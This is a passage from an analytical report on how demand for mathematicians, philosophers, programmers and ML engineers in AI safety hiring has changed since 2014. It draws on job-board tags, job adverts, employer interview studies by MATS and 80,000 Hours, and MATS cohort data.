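The dates help to separate the two explanations. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) announced in August that governance and policy had swapped places with technical safety research in its ranking. Policy postings had already been rising for about a year, so the announcement can't have started the rise. One of its nine reasons for the swap was a "particularly large increase" in governance and policy roles, which suggests that the ranking partly followed the market. This reasoning is somewhat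 circular, because 80,000 Hours may have formed its impression of the market from its own job board.

Staff had probably also become more interested in policy before the announcement. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, written after the release of ChatGPT, already suggested that public attention to AI might be creating opportunities for policy. Someone who believed that in 2023 would have had good reason to look harder for policy vacancies.

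There is also solid evidence of new jobs. Governments held international summits on AI, the US president issued an executive order, and the EU passed its AI Act. The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute later placed 84 postings with a policy tag. A more thorough search a few years earlier would not have found these postings, because the institute did not yet exist.

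The published figures cover only the roles that 80,000 Hours staff accepted, so they can't separate a change in the market from a change in how staff selected roles. A proper test would need every vacancy, including the rejected ones, from the organisations that staff monitored in both 2023 and 2024. A rise in policy's share of all those vacancies would show that the market had changed, and not just that staff were accepting more of the policy roles. On the available evidence, the market very likely moved towards policy, but changes in what staff chose to accept may have exaggerated the shift.

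None of this is much evidence for or against a shift from mathematics to engineering, because research was the most common tag in both years, and both mathematicians and ML engineers can do research.

### What the tags conceal

Some tags changed meaning. Until mid-2024, staff filed strategy jobs under "operations", so the 702 operations postings include an unknown number that would later have been tagged "strategy". The analyst asked Anthropic's model Claude to correct for this by applying the later ratio of strategy to operations, which gave about 554 operations postings. If Claude applied the ratio in the obvious way, operations appeared on roughly 27% of postings before the change and 15% after it. On a graph, demand for operations staff would seem to fall sharply in the summer of 2024 only because the tagging changed. The analyst calls the correction unreliable, since the true ratio may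 have been different in earlier years.

The engineering series has a similar break because, before October 2022, a single "engineering" tag covered both software and physical engineering, according to a forum post republished by The Nonlinear Library. *80k's job board has an amazing Airtable view* reports that a search of the whole board for "engineering" returned 170 jobs, 75% of which had nothing to do with software. The proportion was presumably lower among AI jobs, but anyone extending the series to before October 2022 would need to re-tag the old adverts.

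The number of adverts also doesn't show how many people were hired. In spring 2026, Timaeus, a non-profit that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment, used one advert to look for three research scientists and a research engineer. It also invited expressions of interest from possible research leads, although Timaeus was not actively searching for one. That advert could therefore lead to five hires, or to none. When METR merged several kinds of researcher vacancy into *Member of Technical Staff, Research* in 2026, its number of adverts would have dropped even if it wanted just as many people.

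Senior jobs are probably under-represented in job adverts. Employers often tell 80,000 Hours that they are keen to hire people with long experience, but they may not advertise those jobs. The 2026 analysis includes 349 leadership postings, of which 8.6% ask for research and 2.9% for software engineering. Leaders recruited through private conversations could have different backgrounds, and surveys of hiring managers are a better source of information about them.

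The most serious fault for this question is that the "research" tag is too broad. Timaeus was looking for three types of research scientist. The experimentalist needs strong programming skills in PyTorch, a standard ML library, and should be able to scale experiments to models with more than 10 billion parameters. The theorist needs a graduate degree in mathematics or a closely related subject and must be comfortable proving theorems, but programming is only "a plus". The third is a statistician who can improve the sampling methods behind the group's experiments. All three would most naturally get the research tag, even though the claim about 2014 and 2026 compares the numbers of the first two types.

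In late 2026, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of misaligned AI, listed both an "Empirical Researcher" and a "Researcher, Conceptual Reasoning Capabilities" role on 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research* page.

Research and software engineering jobs are also hard to separate. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* says that its engineers do lots of research and its researchers do lots of engineering. It advises people with engineering backgrounds to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews. So whether a job there counts as research or engineering may depend on which role the person applied for.

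### Reading whole adverts

Full adverts include details that the tags omit, and some survive from well before 2023. The earliest closely fit the usual account. In February 2014, MIRI was looking for "math researchers" to work on what it called Friendly AI theory. Two months later, MIRI's newsletter mentioned that the Future of Humanity Institute was hiring a philosopher to work on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

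By the end of 2015 the institute's requirements were already more mixed. *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (Conn, 2015) lists four vacancies. The institute encouraged people with a very strong background in ML or mathematics to apply for the technical AI safety post. The policy post suited economists and political scientists, the strategy post was open to people from science, technology or philosophy, and the fourth post was about making decisions on uncertain catastrophes.

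The table codes six job adverts by the skills they list. "Required" means the employer insisted on the skill, and "helpful" means it was an advantage or one of several acceptable backgrounds. The coding list also included security and policy, but all six posts are technical and no employer asked for either. The adverts are illustrations, not a sample, so the number of rows of each kind has no significance.

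| Advert | Proof-based mathematics | Philosophy | ML research | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, AI safety fellow, April 2015 | Helpful | – | Helpful | – |
| MIRI, type theory fellow, March 2016 | Helpful | – | – | Required |
| MIRI, software engineer, 2017 | – | – | Helpful | Required |
| DeepMind, research engineer, May 2022 | – | Arguable | Required | Required |
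| Timaeus, theorist, spring 2026 | Required | – | Required | Helpful |
| Google DeepMind, research engineer, July 2026 | – | – | Helpful | Required |

The first advert, *Research position on AI at Future of Humanity Institute* (Dewey, 2015), was for a post in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. It required a degree in mathematics, computer science, statistics or another relevant subject, and described expertise in ML as "desirable but not required". A count by department would have classified the successful candidate as a philosopher, even if their degree was in mathematics or computer science.

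The second example shows how classifying adverts can mislead. MIRI's *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016) asks for experience with functional programming languages, preferably ones such as Coq or Lean that can check proofs. Classified by its requirements alone, it would be a software job. The actual task was to build theorem provers that can construct proofs about programs containing a very similar theorem prover, to study how a system might reason about systems like itself. The job board could easily have tagged it "research" and "software engineering", the same pair of tags as a job training language models.

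Google DeepMind's two adverts give a misleading comparison for a related reason. In 2022, DeepMind said it would probably interview a research engineer applicant who could reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists as minimum requirements a computing degree or equivalent experience, some experience with research teams, and three years in software development, ML engineering or ML research. DeepMind therefore appears in the table to have cared less about ML in 2026 than in 2022, but the duties in the 2026 advert include developing new alignment methods and interpretability techniques for the most advanced models, which require ML. A careful coder would record duties separately from requirements, and then mark ML research as required in this advert and mathematics as required in MIRI's.

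The "arguable" entry reflects another of DeepMind's requirements in 2022, that applicants be able to reason about AI systems nobody had built yet. An interviewer might ask whether an assistant that learned about its own training would try to interfere with it. DeepMind said that such a question has no correct answer and that it wanted to see how people think about confusing problems. This is close to philosophy, although the advert doesn't use the word. The team also had several "primarily conceptual" projects, but DeepMind said that research scientists working on them would still need some practical ML knowledge and would have a coding interview.

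Successive adverts from one employer are easier to compare than adverts from different employers, which may not be similar. MIRI advertised for mathematicians in 2014. Its 2017 advert, *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings*, asked for broad and deep programming skills and offered work such as replicating recent ML papers. This was a shift towards engineering at an institute usually associated with theory. *Technical Governance Researcher*, an advert still circulating in 2026, reflects MIRI's later turn to policy.

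The surviving adverts from OpenAI and Anthropic show no such turn, because both companies wanted ML skills from the start. *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* advertised one role for ML engineers and another for ML researchers when GPT-3 was still OpenAI's newest language model. Andy Jones's 2021 job notice said Anthropic was looking for people who could contribute code to major ML libraries, "as this is what all our research reduces to". Demand across the field can therefore shift because new employers arrive, even if existing employers keep asking for the same skills.

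An advert's wording can also stay the same after the job has changed. Anthropic asked for "significant software, ML, or research engineering experience" in both its April 2024 advert for *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* and its advert for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, which was live in January 2026. A researcher coding the adverts would find no change between them. Yet a few months later Timaeus wrote that its bottleneck had shifted from carrying out research to checking and directing the work of AI assistants, and that it would favour people who had supervised graduate students. We can't tell from the adverts whether Anthropic's needs had hardly changed or nobody had rewritten the template.

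Recent adverts still mention mathematics, but the word covers different skills. In its advert for *Researcher, Alignment Science*, live in June 2026, OpenAI asks for "mathematical rigor" and mentions maths contests as one sign of problem-solving ability. The job is to train and evaluate large models, mostly with reinforcement learning. Counting every advert that mentions mathematics would therefore group OpenAI's experimenters with the theorist at Timaeus.

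Some employers continued to seek theorists. *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, from around 2022, advertised a post at ALTER, a charity based in Israel, for a researcher with a record of "proving non-trivial original theorems". The Alignment Research Center wrote in a hiring notice that it needed people with a strong theoretical background more than in its previous round, because its work had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Including Timaeus, three employers wanted theorists well after the field had supposedly moved away from theory. These adverts rule out the strongest version of the claim, that demand for theorists had ended, but they don't show how large the demand was.

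Measuring it would require a sample, which could be 100 adverts drawn at random from the 1,571 research postings and read in full, with two people independently coding the duties and requirements. If about 10% called for proof-based mathematics, the estimate from a sample of that size would usually be within six percentage points of the true figure. The board's tagged data start in 2023, so a matching figure for 2014 would have to come from archived vacancy pages. Those pages would miss some of the demand for mathematicians, because MIRI told interested mathematicians to apply for one of its research workshops instead of applying directly for the job.

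## What employers and career guides say they need

In 2014, someone who hoped to work at MIRI would have learned more about what it needed from its reading list than from its vacancies. Since then, employers and career advisers have published reading lists, recruiting posts and summaries of interviews, which together cover the whole period of the usual account. Some of these documents were meant for teaching and others for recruiting, so differences between them may reflect their purposes rather than a change in what employers wanted.

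### MIRI's reading list

In the *MIRI Research Guide*, Soares (2014) suggested that the shortest path to a job at MIRI was to study the mostly mathematical textbooks and papers it listed, then attend workshops and contribute something new. The guide is good evidence of what one employer wanted, because Soares wrote it to help outsiders become researchers.

MIRI needed the mathematics for particular problems. In one of Soares's examples, a complicated machine inside a box will send a ball out of one of two chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can use ordinary probability theory. But someone who knows exactly how the machine works may still not have had time to work out where the ball will go. Probability theory can't represent this second kind of doubt, which Soares calls logical uncertainty, because it assumes that people already know every consequence of what they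 know. Building a theory of logical uncertainty takes logic and probability but very little code.

Logical uncertainty is also a heading in MIRI's technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Other headings are decision theory and Vingean reflection, which concerns how an agent can trust a successor that reasons better than it does. The skills a research agenda requires have to be inferred from its topics, but in agent foundations that inference is fairly safe.

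Some readers of the 2014 guide complained that it left out modern AI. Soares replied that modern AI was useful background but not a prerequisite, and compared MIRI's position with Claude Shannon's in 1950. Shannon described an algorithm that would play perfect chess given enough computing power, and he didn't need to know the tricks used in existing chess programs to do so. The people who built the program that beat Garry Kasparov half a century later did need such knowledge. Soares expected safety research to reach the same stage eventually.

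The list replaced an older one by Louie Helm, titled "Recommended Courses for MIRI Math Researchers", and dropped its recommendations on functional programming, algorithms, parallel computing and ML. The rule for inclusion had changed, so these cuts don't necessarily show that MIRI moved away from engineering in 2014. Helm had apparently included anything that seemed useful, while Soares included only what people needed to follow MIRI's current research.

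MIRI had three full-time researchers at the time, so its guide shows what a very small employer wanted. One reader doubted that the guide's advice reflected what the problem required, arguing that an institute full of mathematicians will recommend mathematics, just as a company full of C# programmers will recommend C#. Another replied that MIRI had hired mathematicians because its work required them. Both could be right, since MIRI's chosen problems did require mathematics and people with other training might have chosen different problems and made as much progress on safety. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's later calls for engineers.

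The guide offers little support for the "philosophy" part of the usual account. One reader asked whether a moral philosophy textbook belonged on the list, and another answered that philosophy would probably be useless at that point. Neither spoke for MIRI, but the clearest evidence that anyone wanted philosophers comes from the Future of Humanity Institute's adverts. Even "mathematician" is a loose fit for MIRI. Another early description of its research was theory-heavy computer science with a lot of logic, not what a mathematician would consider mathematical research.

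### Programmers first, then ML engineers

MIRI began asking for programmers within three years. In September 2016 it updated the guide with a note about a second research agenda, focused on ML. MIRI (2017) said it was looking for software engineers that year because it wanted to try out some of its ideas in code. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) asked for people who "natively think in math or code". Applicants needed to be about as good as a strong Google programmer, but they didn't need a PhD, research experience or any background in ML.

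That last exemption affects how the shift is dated. MIRI described its new work as computer science with clear feedback, such as whether a program passes the compiler's checks or whether a proof exists. Neither kind of feedback requires training a neural network, so the 2018 post is evidence of demand for programmers but not for ML engineers. MIRI also kept a separate way in for mathematicians, recommending a summer programme to people interested in agent foundations.

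Around the time of the post, MIRI said it wanted dozens of engineers and expected to hire about ten in the following year. It later reported hiring about five.

Soares's guide now combines advice from several years on one web page. A note from March 2019, placed above the list of set theory and logic textbooks, invites software engineers to apply without knowing anything about MIRI's research. A note from June 2022 says that MIRI is hiring less and suggests contacting Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. The textbook list dates from 2014 but was later edited, since its statistics entry refers to the ML agenda from 2016. Anyone who treats the whole page as a record of the early field will therefore overestimate how much ML MIRI originally asked for.

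In November 2018, the same month as MIRI's post, 80,000 Hours published its guide to ML engineering for safety, which treated software engineering and ML engineering as separate requirements. Some jobs required a computing degree or similar experience and the ability to pass a Google software engineering interview. Others also required the ability to implement and debug ML algorithms, which 80,000 Hours expected to take at least 200 hours of practice. Three of the guide's seven example vacancies, at OpenAI, MIRI and a research organisation called Ought, required no ML experience, but the examples were hand-picked, so the proportion means little.

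The guide also describes how Daniel Ziegler, a good programmer with only basic ML knowledge, prepared for a job at OpenAI. In early 2018, Ziegler and a housemate spent about six weeks reading 20 to 30 papers and rebuilding their main algorithms, which took two to ten days each. Ziegler then joined OpenAI's safety team as an ML engineer, but later wished for a little more time on the mathematical fundamentals. If six weeks can turn a programmer into an ML engineer, a shift in demand from programmers to ML engineers is a much smaller change than a shift from logicians to either.

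By 2021 employers had a new reason to want engineers. In *AI safety needs great engineers*, Andy Jones of Anthropic attributed this to GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in May 2020. Before then, researchers could only predict what might go wrong with advanced systems. GPT-3 wasn't dangerous in the same way, but it plausibly had some of the same faults, so people could run experiments on it. Those experiments depended on custom software of up to millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had learned to work with that much code. Jones gave applicants the same test as Anthropic's job notice, a "substantial pull request" (a sizeable proposed code change) for a major ML library.

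In a comment, Jones described the missing skills as "not particularly ML, but numerical and distributed systems experience". Distributed systems are programs that run across many machines. Jones thought that someone who already knew calculus, linear algebra and probability could catch up in a few months of full-time work. The engineers Anthropic wanted in 2021 were therefore closer to MIRI's programmers of 2018 than the phrase "ML engineering" suggests, although they would be working on ML models.

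The post has some weaknesses as evidence of demand across the field. Jones worked for the company that was hiring, and described the post in a message to a mailing list as a "long-form pitch for the role". But Jones also reported that several other safety organisations felt the same, and an employee of Cohere, a company that builds language models, commented that its safety team was short of similar people. The shortage was of very good engineers. Plenty of people wanted to become one, and another commenter said that Redwood Research had just received 500 applications for 30 places on an ML training course.

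The text has also changed since 2021. The LessWrong version now lists Apollo Research, which opened in 2023, among the groups to apply to.

In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to its 2018 guide saying that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than before. It gave Jones's post, one company's recruiting pitch, as its example, so the note and the post are not separate signs of rising demand.

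### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

The evidence before 2024 comes from what individual employers wrote. In the winter and spring of 2024, staff at MATS, a third party, interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders, strategists and policy experts for 30 minutes to two hours each. They wanted to check a common claim that AI safety was mainly short of research leaders, and found it only partly true.

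MATS sorted researchers into three types:

- Connectors build new conceptual approaches and link them to experiments. One example was Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback.
- Iterators run experiments fast, learn from the results and run more. MATS named Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as one.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research themselves but contribute most by managing people and projects and by communicating.

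The study then ranked what each kind of organisation wanted most.

| Type of organisation | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with under 10 FTEs | Iterators | ML engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10–30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

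The last row is partly an inference. Funders told MATS they wanted more proposals on established research directions and fewer speculative new ones, and MATS concluded funders would prefer that independent researchers work as Iterators. Academics also mostly wanted Iterators, but valued Connectors more than the companies and small organisations did. MATS left out governance organisations because it had too little data on them.

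The low ranking of Connectors is weak evidence about demand for mathematicians, because an agent-foundations researcher of 2014 falls mostly outside the three types. MATS says that most Connectors can design and run experiments themselves, and the study mainly covers work on current kinds of AI system. MATS says separately that there were few opportunities for purely theoretical work that didn't build on those systems. The table therefore supports the usual account less strongly than it would if "Connector" were the 2024 name for the theorists of 2014 and "Iterator" the name for the engineers.

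A remark about the companies offers stronger support. Virtually every role on their safety teams had a very high bar for software development, because someone without that skill would be overwhelmed by the company's code. These employers required programming skill from all three types, so a Connector with excellent ideas but weak code would probably have failed the interview, just as a weak programmer of the Iterator type would.

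A reader of the study objected that it measured demand for Connectors by asking existing organisations how many they need, which is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection is quite strong because, by MATS's own description, most small organisations had formed around one Connector's idea and were hiring people to pursue it. If ten such organisations each say they don't need a second Connector, we learn nothing about whether an eleventh with a new idea would be valuable. One of the study's authors replied that they had deliberately said little about what founding new organisations would require. The ranking is still useful to someone seeking a job at an existing organisation, but a funder deciding which ideas to support should give it much less weight.

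A member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that managers were the team's most important hire at that point, which seemed to conflict with a ranking that put Iterators first at the big companies. The MATS author answered that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. A team can therefore want a manager most urgently and still hire mostly Iterators, so the type ranked first can depend on whether the ranking measures urgency or number of positions.

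The same author said that many interviewees had asked for about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. That would make about 82% of hires Iterators, 16% Amplifiers and 2–3% Connectors. These proportions are the closest thing in the study to a composition, but they come from a paraphrase of the interviews, not a tally of answers.

### The shortage of supervisors in 2025

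John Teichman repeated the exercise for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 interviews. Technical organisations still preferred Iterators who could work quickly on established agendas, but their most serious shortage was of senior people who could supervise others.

One senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. An organisation with money to spare may therefore be unable to take on the juniors it likes, and it hires people who need little supervision instead. It also becomes very cautious about hiring, since a bad hire would take up scarce supervision. Employers told Teichman that they relied most on having worked with a candidate directly, or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had.

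Suppose, for illustration, that each senior researcher can supervise four juniors. A field with 50 seniors then has room for 200 juniors, however many good applicants there are, and each additional senior makes room for four more. Employers can therefore complain of a talent shortage while talented people fail to find work. Teichman found, however, that some larger organisations had enough supervisors but couldn't get internal approval for new posts.

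In 2024, interviewees at growing organisations also described a management shortage, but they wanted Amplifiers with good people skills and some familiarity with AI safety. Research vision was optional because the existing leaders could supply it. By late 2025, the shortage was of people who could set a research agenda and mentor others. Organisations' needs may have changed, or Teichman may have talked to different organisations and described the same shortage in other words.

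MATS reported that most of the technical organisations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. For now, they wanted Iterators with good "research taste", meaning the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance.

### Comparing the answers

In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed the heads of safety organisations about hiring. Around the same time, BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke with hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*.

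| Study | When | Who answered | What they discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first study | Early 2024 | 31 researchers, leaders, funders, strategists and policy experts | Types of technical researcher wanted |
| MATS, second study | Late 2025 | 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders | Hiring needs and obstacles, mostly technical, with some governance |
| 80,000 Hours | Mid-2025 | 38 people running organisations | Future hires, preparation, and the hardest qualities to find |
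| BlueDot | By spring 2026 | More than 10 hiring managers | Needs in research, policy and communications |

Comparing the two MATS studies gives only weak evidence of change. The first drew on a wider range of people, while the second concentrated on people who hire, lead research or fund it. Different staff wrote them up. Neither study lists the organisations involved, so nobody outside MATS can check how much the two samples overlap.

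Neither study counts its answers either, so an expectation held by "a majority" of technical organisations might be held by just over half of them or by nearly all. Teichman calls the second study a synthesis of impressions and "not a quantitative study". Counts would have been of limited help because the groups were so small. Even if both groups had been random samples of employers, a change of up to about 27 percentage points in the share preferring Iterators could easily have been due to chance.

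The forecasts have no track record yet. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally assessed it. Teichman's impression was that the three types had lasted but the emphasis was shifting. A formal check might have found little to assess, because interviewees in 2024 disagreed in their predictions about future needs. Agreement that Connectors will gain value is new in the 2025 study. It could mean that AI's effects had become clearer to employers, or just that the idea had become popular.

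Respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey found it hardest to hire excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Engineers, mathematicians, and Iterators are not on the list. This needn't contradict MATS, because the scarcest profiles aren't necessarily the ones employers hire most. The survey also covered the whole range of roles, while the MATS interviews were mostly about technical research.

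The survey and MATS also seem to disagree about how much experience candidates need. Several of the survey's respondents said that a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant work, could become employable after a BlueDot course or a fellowship, whereas MATS describes employers holding out for senior candidates. The respondents excluded technical AI research from that advice, which removes most of the conflict. The remaining disagreement may come from the survey's purpose, since 80,000 Hours published the results in a newsletter meant to encourage job hunters.

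It isn't clear how close the respondents were to hiring decisions. The cross-posted version, Barnes (2025), *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, calls them hiring managers in the title but people running organisations in the text. The director of a large organisation may know that it has trouble finding a chief of staff, but may not know why engineers keep failing its coding interview. Barnes gives no numbers for any answer.

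BlueDot reached much the same conclusion as MATS. Hiring managers wanted people who could "own and lead work independently", and would accept a strong record from outside AI safety. BlueDot illustrates this with four profiles, for engineering, research, communications and policy, each combining what several employers described. The profiles don't show how many people of each kind those employers wanted. The post ends by recommending BlueDot's own course as the way to gain the missing background. The 80,000 Hours survey gives that advice some outside support, because respondents mentioned BlueDot courses more than any other programme.

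Agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it would be in a larger field, because they may have interviewed some of the same people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviews all the public material on hiring needs from about the three years before April 2026. Apart from its section on grantmaking, the review relies heavily on MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd. MATS has a stake in the answer because it trains researchers and tries to place them in jobs. Zurek found almost nothing public about hiring at governance organisations, and noticed that many posts never define "research", so a governance group that said it needed researchers might mean lawyers.

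The sources measure different things at different times. In 2014 Soares listed subjects to study, and in 2018 and 2021 recruiters set standards for programming. By 2024 MATS was sorting people by how they work, using types such as Connector and Iterator that could each include both mathematicians and engineers. The next year, 80,000 Hours asked who was hard to find. These sources support the claim that several well-known employers began asking for strong programming between 2017 and 2021. They can't show whether the share of employers wanting mathematicians fell after 2021, because the later studies didn't measure this.

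### Coding agents and the skills employers test

The best evidence on how AI has changed hiring comes from a single team, AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind. According to *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), the team's researchers still have to be fairly skilled engineers, but the team mostly cares about how productive applicants will be with strong coding agents. Applicants may use agents without limit in every engineering interview, and Farquhar and Shah expect most who choose not to will fail.

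In an earlier notice, from February 2025, the same Google DeepMind team invited strong software engineers with some ML background to apply, and said it planned to concentrate on engineers in its first round of hiring. Engineering still mattered in July 2026, but by then the team had changed how it judged the skill. The minimum requirements in its formal advert that month don't mention agents, so a study of adverts alone would miss the change.

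The older tests measured what people could do by themselves. In 2018 the standard was a Google interview, in 2021 it was Jones's pull request, and in 2022 DeepMind asked whether applicants could reproduce an ML paper in a few hundred hours. A capable agent now does much of that work, so passing one of these tests with an agent's help shows less about a person than passing it alone did. The person contributes by deciding what to build, noticing when the agent has gone wrong, and knowing whether to trust the result.

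The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 had already seen this difference among their staff. Senior engineers recognised when an AI system's code was badly designed and told it what to fix, while junior engineers often accepted tangled code that someone had to rewrite. If that is typical, agents widen the gap between experienced and inexperienced engineers and worsen the shortage of supervisors. Timaeus's preference for people who had supervised graduate students, stated in its spring 2026 advert, fits this account. MATS has changed its own selection in the same direction, and offered a test of research taste to applicants to some of its summer 2026 streams.

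Career advice has also changed. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, recorded in May 2026, Todd says that organisations often name operations, communications and policy as their main shortages, although more technical researchers would still be welcome. Todd ran the 2025 survey with Barnes, so his account may partly rest on the same evidence. The episode summary describes engineers who review AI-written code as busier and more valuable than ever, but this claim is about engineers in general, not safety teams.

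It is much less certain whether agents will reduce the number of engineers safety teams want. Interviewees in the 2025 MATS study expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. Todd points out that automating part of a job often increases employment in it, at least for a while. For example, radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so software that reads scans leaves most of their work in place, and US hospitals still pay them very well.

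How agents affect a safety team's need for Iterators depends on how much work is waiting. If agents halve the time an Iterator spends on each experiment, a team with a fixed list of experiments needs half as many Iterators. A team with a long backlog, like those described by company staff interviewed in 2024, might want as many as before or more, since each would get twice as much done. The limit would then be the number of people who can choose the experiments and judge the results. Most of the technical organisations interviewed in 2025 expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, so late 2027 would be a reasonable time to ask them again.

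## Training programmes: tracks offered and people admitted

As well as interviewing employers, MATS decides which newcomers to train. In 2024, a cohort had about 60 places, equal to 12% of the technical safety researchers in the field, which MATS put at about 500. Its staff worried that backing too many mentors of one kind could shift the composition of the whole field.

MATS divides its work into tracks, which are broad kinds of work that applicants choose from, and streams, which are individual mentors' or teams' groups within a track. The list of streams is evidence of demand because it reflects what senior researchers want to supervise and what MATS is willing to support. The people admitted, called fellows, add to the field's supply of workers.

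### The mix of work, cohort by cohort

MATS began in the early 2020s as the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). Its goal, according to SERI's announcement, *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, was to get more people to work on alignment theory. The final task in the first trial was to explain and extend an earlier piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post. The funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) still used the original name when it supported the third cohort. The name later became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and the Alignment Forum's page on the programme, *SERI MATS*, now expands the acronym as Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security.

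Changes in the MATS programme's name don't reliably show when its work changed. The name still included "Theory" in late August 2025, although most fellows had been running experiments for years. MATS dropped the word at about the time it opened a track called Theory.

Project counts are better evidence. In summer 2023, a third of the 60 fellows' final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous abilities, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations. Some projects fell into several categories, and some fellows' work wasn't presented.

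Interpretability then grew sharply, though by how much depends on the measure. Mechanistic interpretability featured in 20% of presentations in the summer and 37% in the winter of 2023–24, so its share less than doubled. Interpretability as a whole made up 44% of fellows' research that winter and featured in 52% of presentations. Comparing this 52% with the summer's 20% would overstate the growth, at more than 2.5 times, because the summer figure covers only mechanistic interpretability.

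One interpretability mentor supervised 10 of the 63 fellows that winter. If that mentor had not taken part and the 10 places had stayed empty, interpretability's share of fellows' research would have fallen from 44% to about a third.

MATS staff thought interpretability was over-represented and planned to cut it to 35% of fellows' research for summer 2024, while raising oversight and control from 17% to 27%. Control research is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Staff said at the time that interpretability still attracted the most interest from applicants and would-be mentors. The planned cut therefore reflected what MATS thought the field needed rather than what newcomers wanted to do.

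The table covers the three main areas of empirical work. The last column compares interpretability with only the other two, so adding a governance or security track can't lower the figure.

| Cohort | What the figures count | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control | Interpretability's share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows' research | 44% | 18% | 17% | 56% |
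| Summer 2024 | Planned research | 35% | 17% | 27% | 44% |
| Summer 2025 | Posters | 11 | 14 | 21 | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 | 25% |

The posters are those MATS (2025) listed after its summer symposium. The last row comes from MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, part of an unsigned analysis of the programme's admissions. It counts one team under both interpretability and control, and leaves out an interpretability mentor who selects fellows separately.

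Interpretability has probably declined relative to other tracks, since MATS announced the change in advance and three later figures also show a decline. The size of the decline is much less certain, because a poster can have one author or three and a stream can have one fellow or ten. Track labels are also imprecise. One poster in the evaluations list used probes and activation steering, which read and alter a network's internal activity, to study how a model represents itself, and many researchers would call that interpretability.

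### Changing tracks

MATS has also changed its tracks often enough to break any series based on them.

| Cohort | Tracks |
|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | Oversight and control; evaluations; interpretability; governance and strategy; agency |
| Summer 2025 | The same five, plus security |
| Summer 2026 | Empirical; theory; policy and strategy; technical governance; compute infrastructure |
| Autumn 2026 | Empirical; theory; strategy and forecasting; policy and governance; systems security; biosecurity; founding and field-building |

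MATS's *Summer 2025* mentions five tracks, but MATS described six on its application page. The track list changed more in summer 2026, when MATS combined interpretability, evaluations and control into one "Empirical" track. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program* has a copy of the track list from March 2026. MATS (2026) then announced seven tracks for the autumn, two of them new.

An increase in governance fellows is especially easy to misread as growing interest in governance work. Until 2024, MATS focused on technical research and excluded governance, so policy researchers had almost no way to join. According to MATS, the summer 2024 cohort had at least four governance mentors. A graph of governance fellows would therefore start near zero and climb, even if the number of people wanting to do this work had stayed constant.

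### Who decides the mix

In summer 2022, MATS accepted every researcher who applied to be a mentor, so the mix of work depended on who volunteered. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to mentor and requested a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected only 80 places. By the winter 2026 cohort, it was accepting 27% of mentor applicants. As the number of applicants grew, the mix came to depend much more on the people selecting the mentors.

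In the winter 2024–25 round, 12 outside advisers did much of the selection of MATS mentors. They came from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. MATS generally accepted mentors with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, and took some rated between 5 and 7 to keep a variety of research. It accepted a smaller share of mentor applicants in interpretability than in evaluations and control. Grantmakers could therefore influence the mix of research through the advisory panel as well as through funding.

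The policy of keeping a variety of research makes the number of theorists hard to interpret. If MATS reserves places for neglected areas, theory can keep its share even as most employers lose interest in it. The advisers could also cut an area that still has plenty of willing mentors and applicants.

### How much theory remains

MATS's agency track was the closest equivalent to agent foundations in 2024 and 2025. It covered work on how ideal agents behave and interact, including agent foundations and cooperation between AI systems. Nine of the summer 2025 posters were in this track. Judging by their abstracts, about half were mainly theoretical, including one that proposed mathematical foundations for agents made up of smaller agents. Others reported experiments on language models, including one on how models negotiate with weaker ones.

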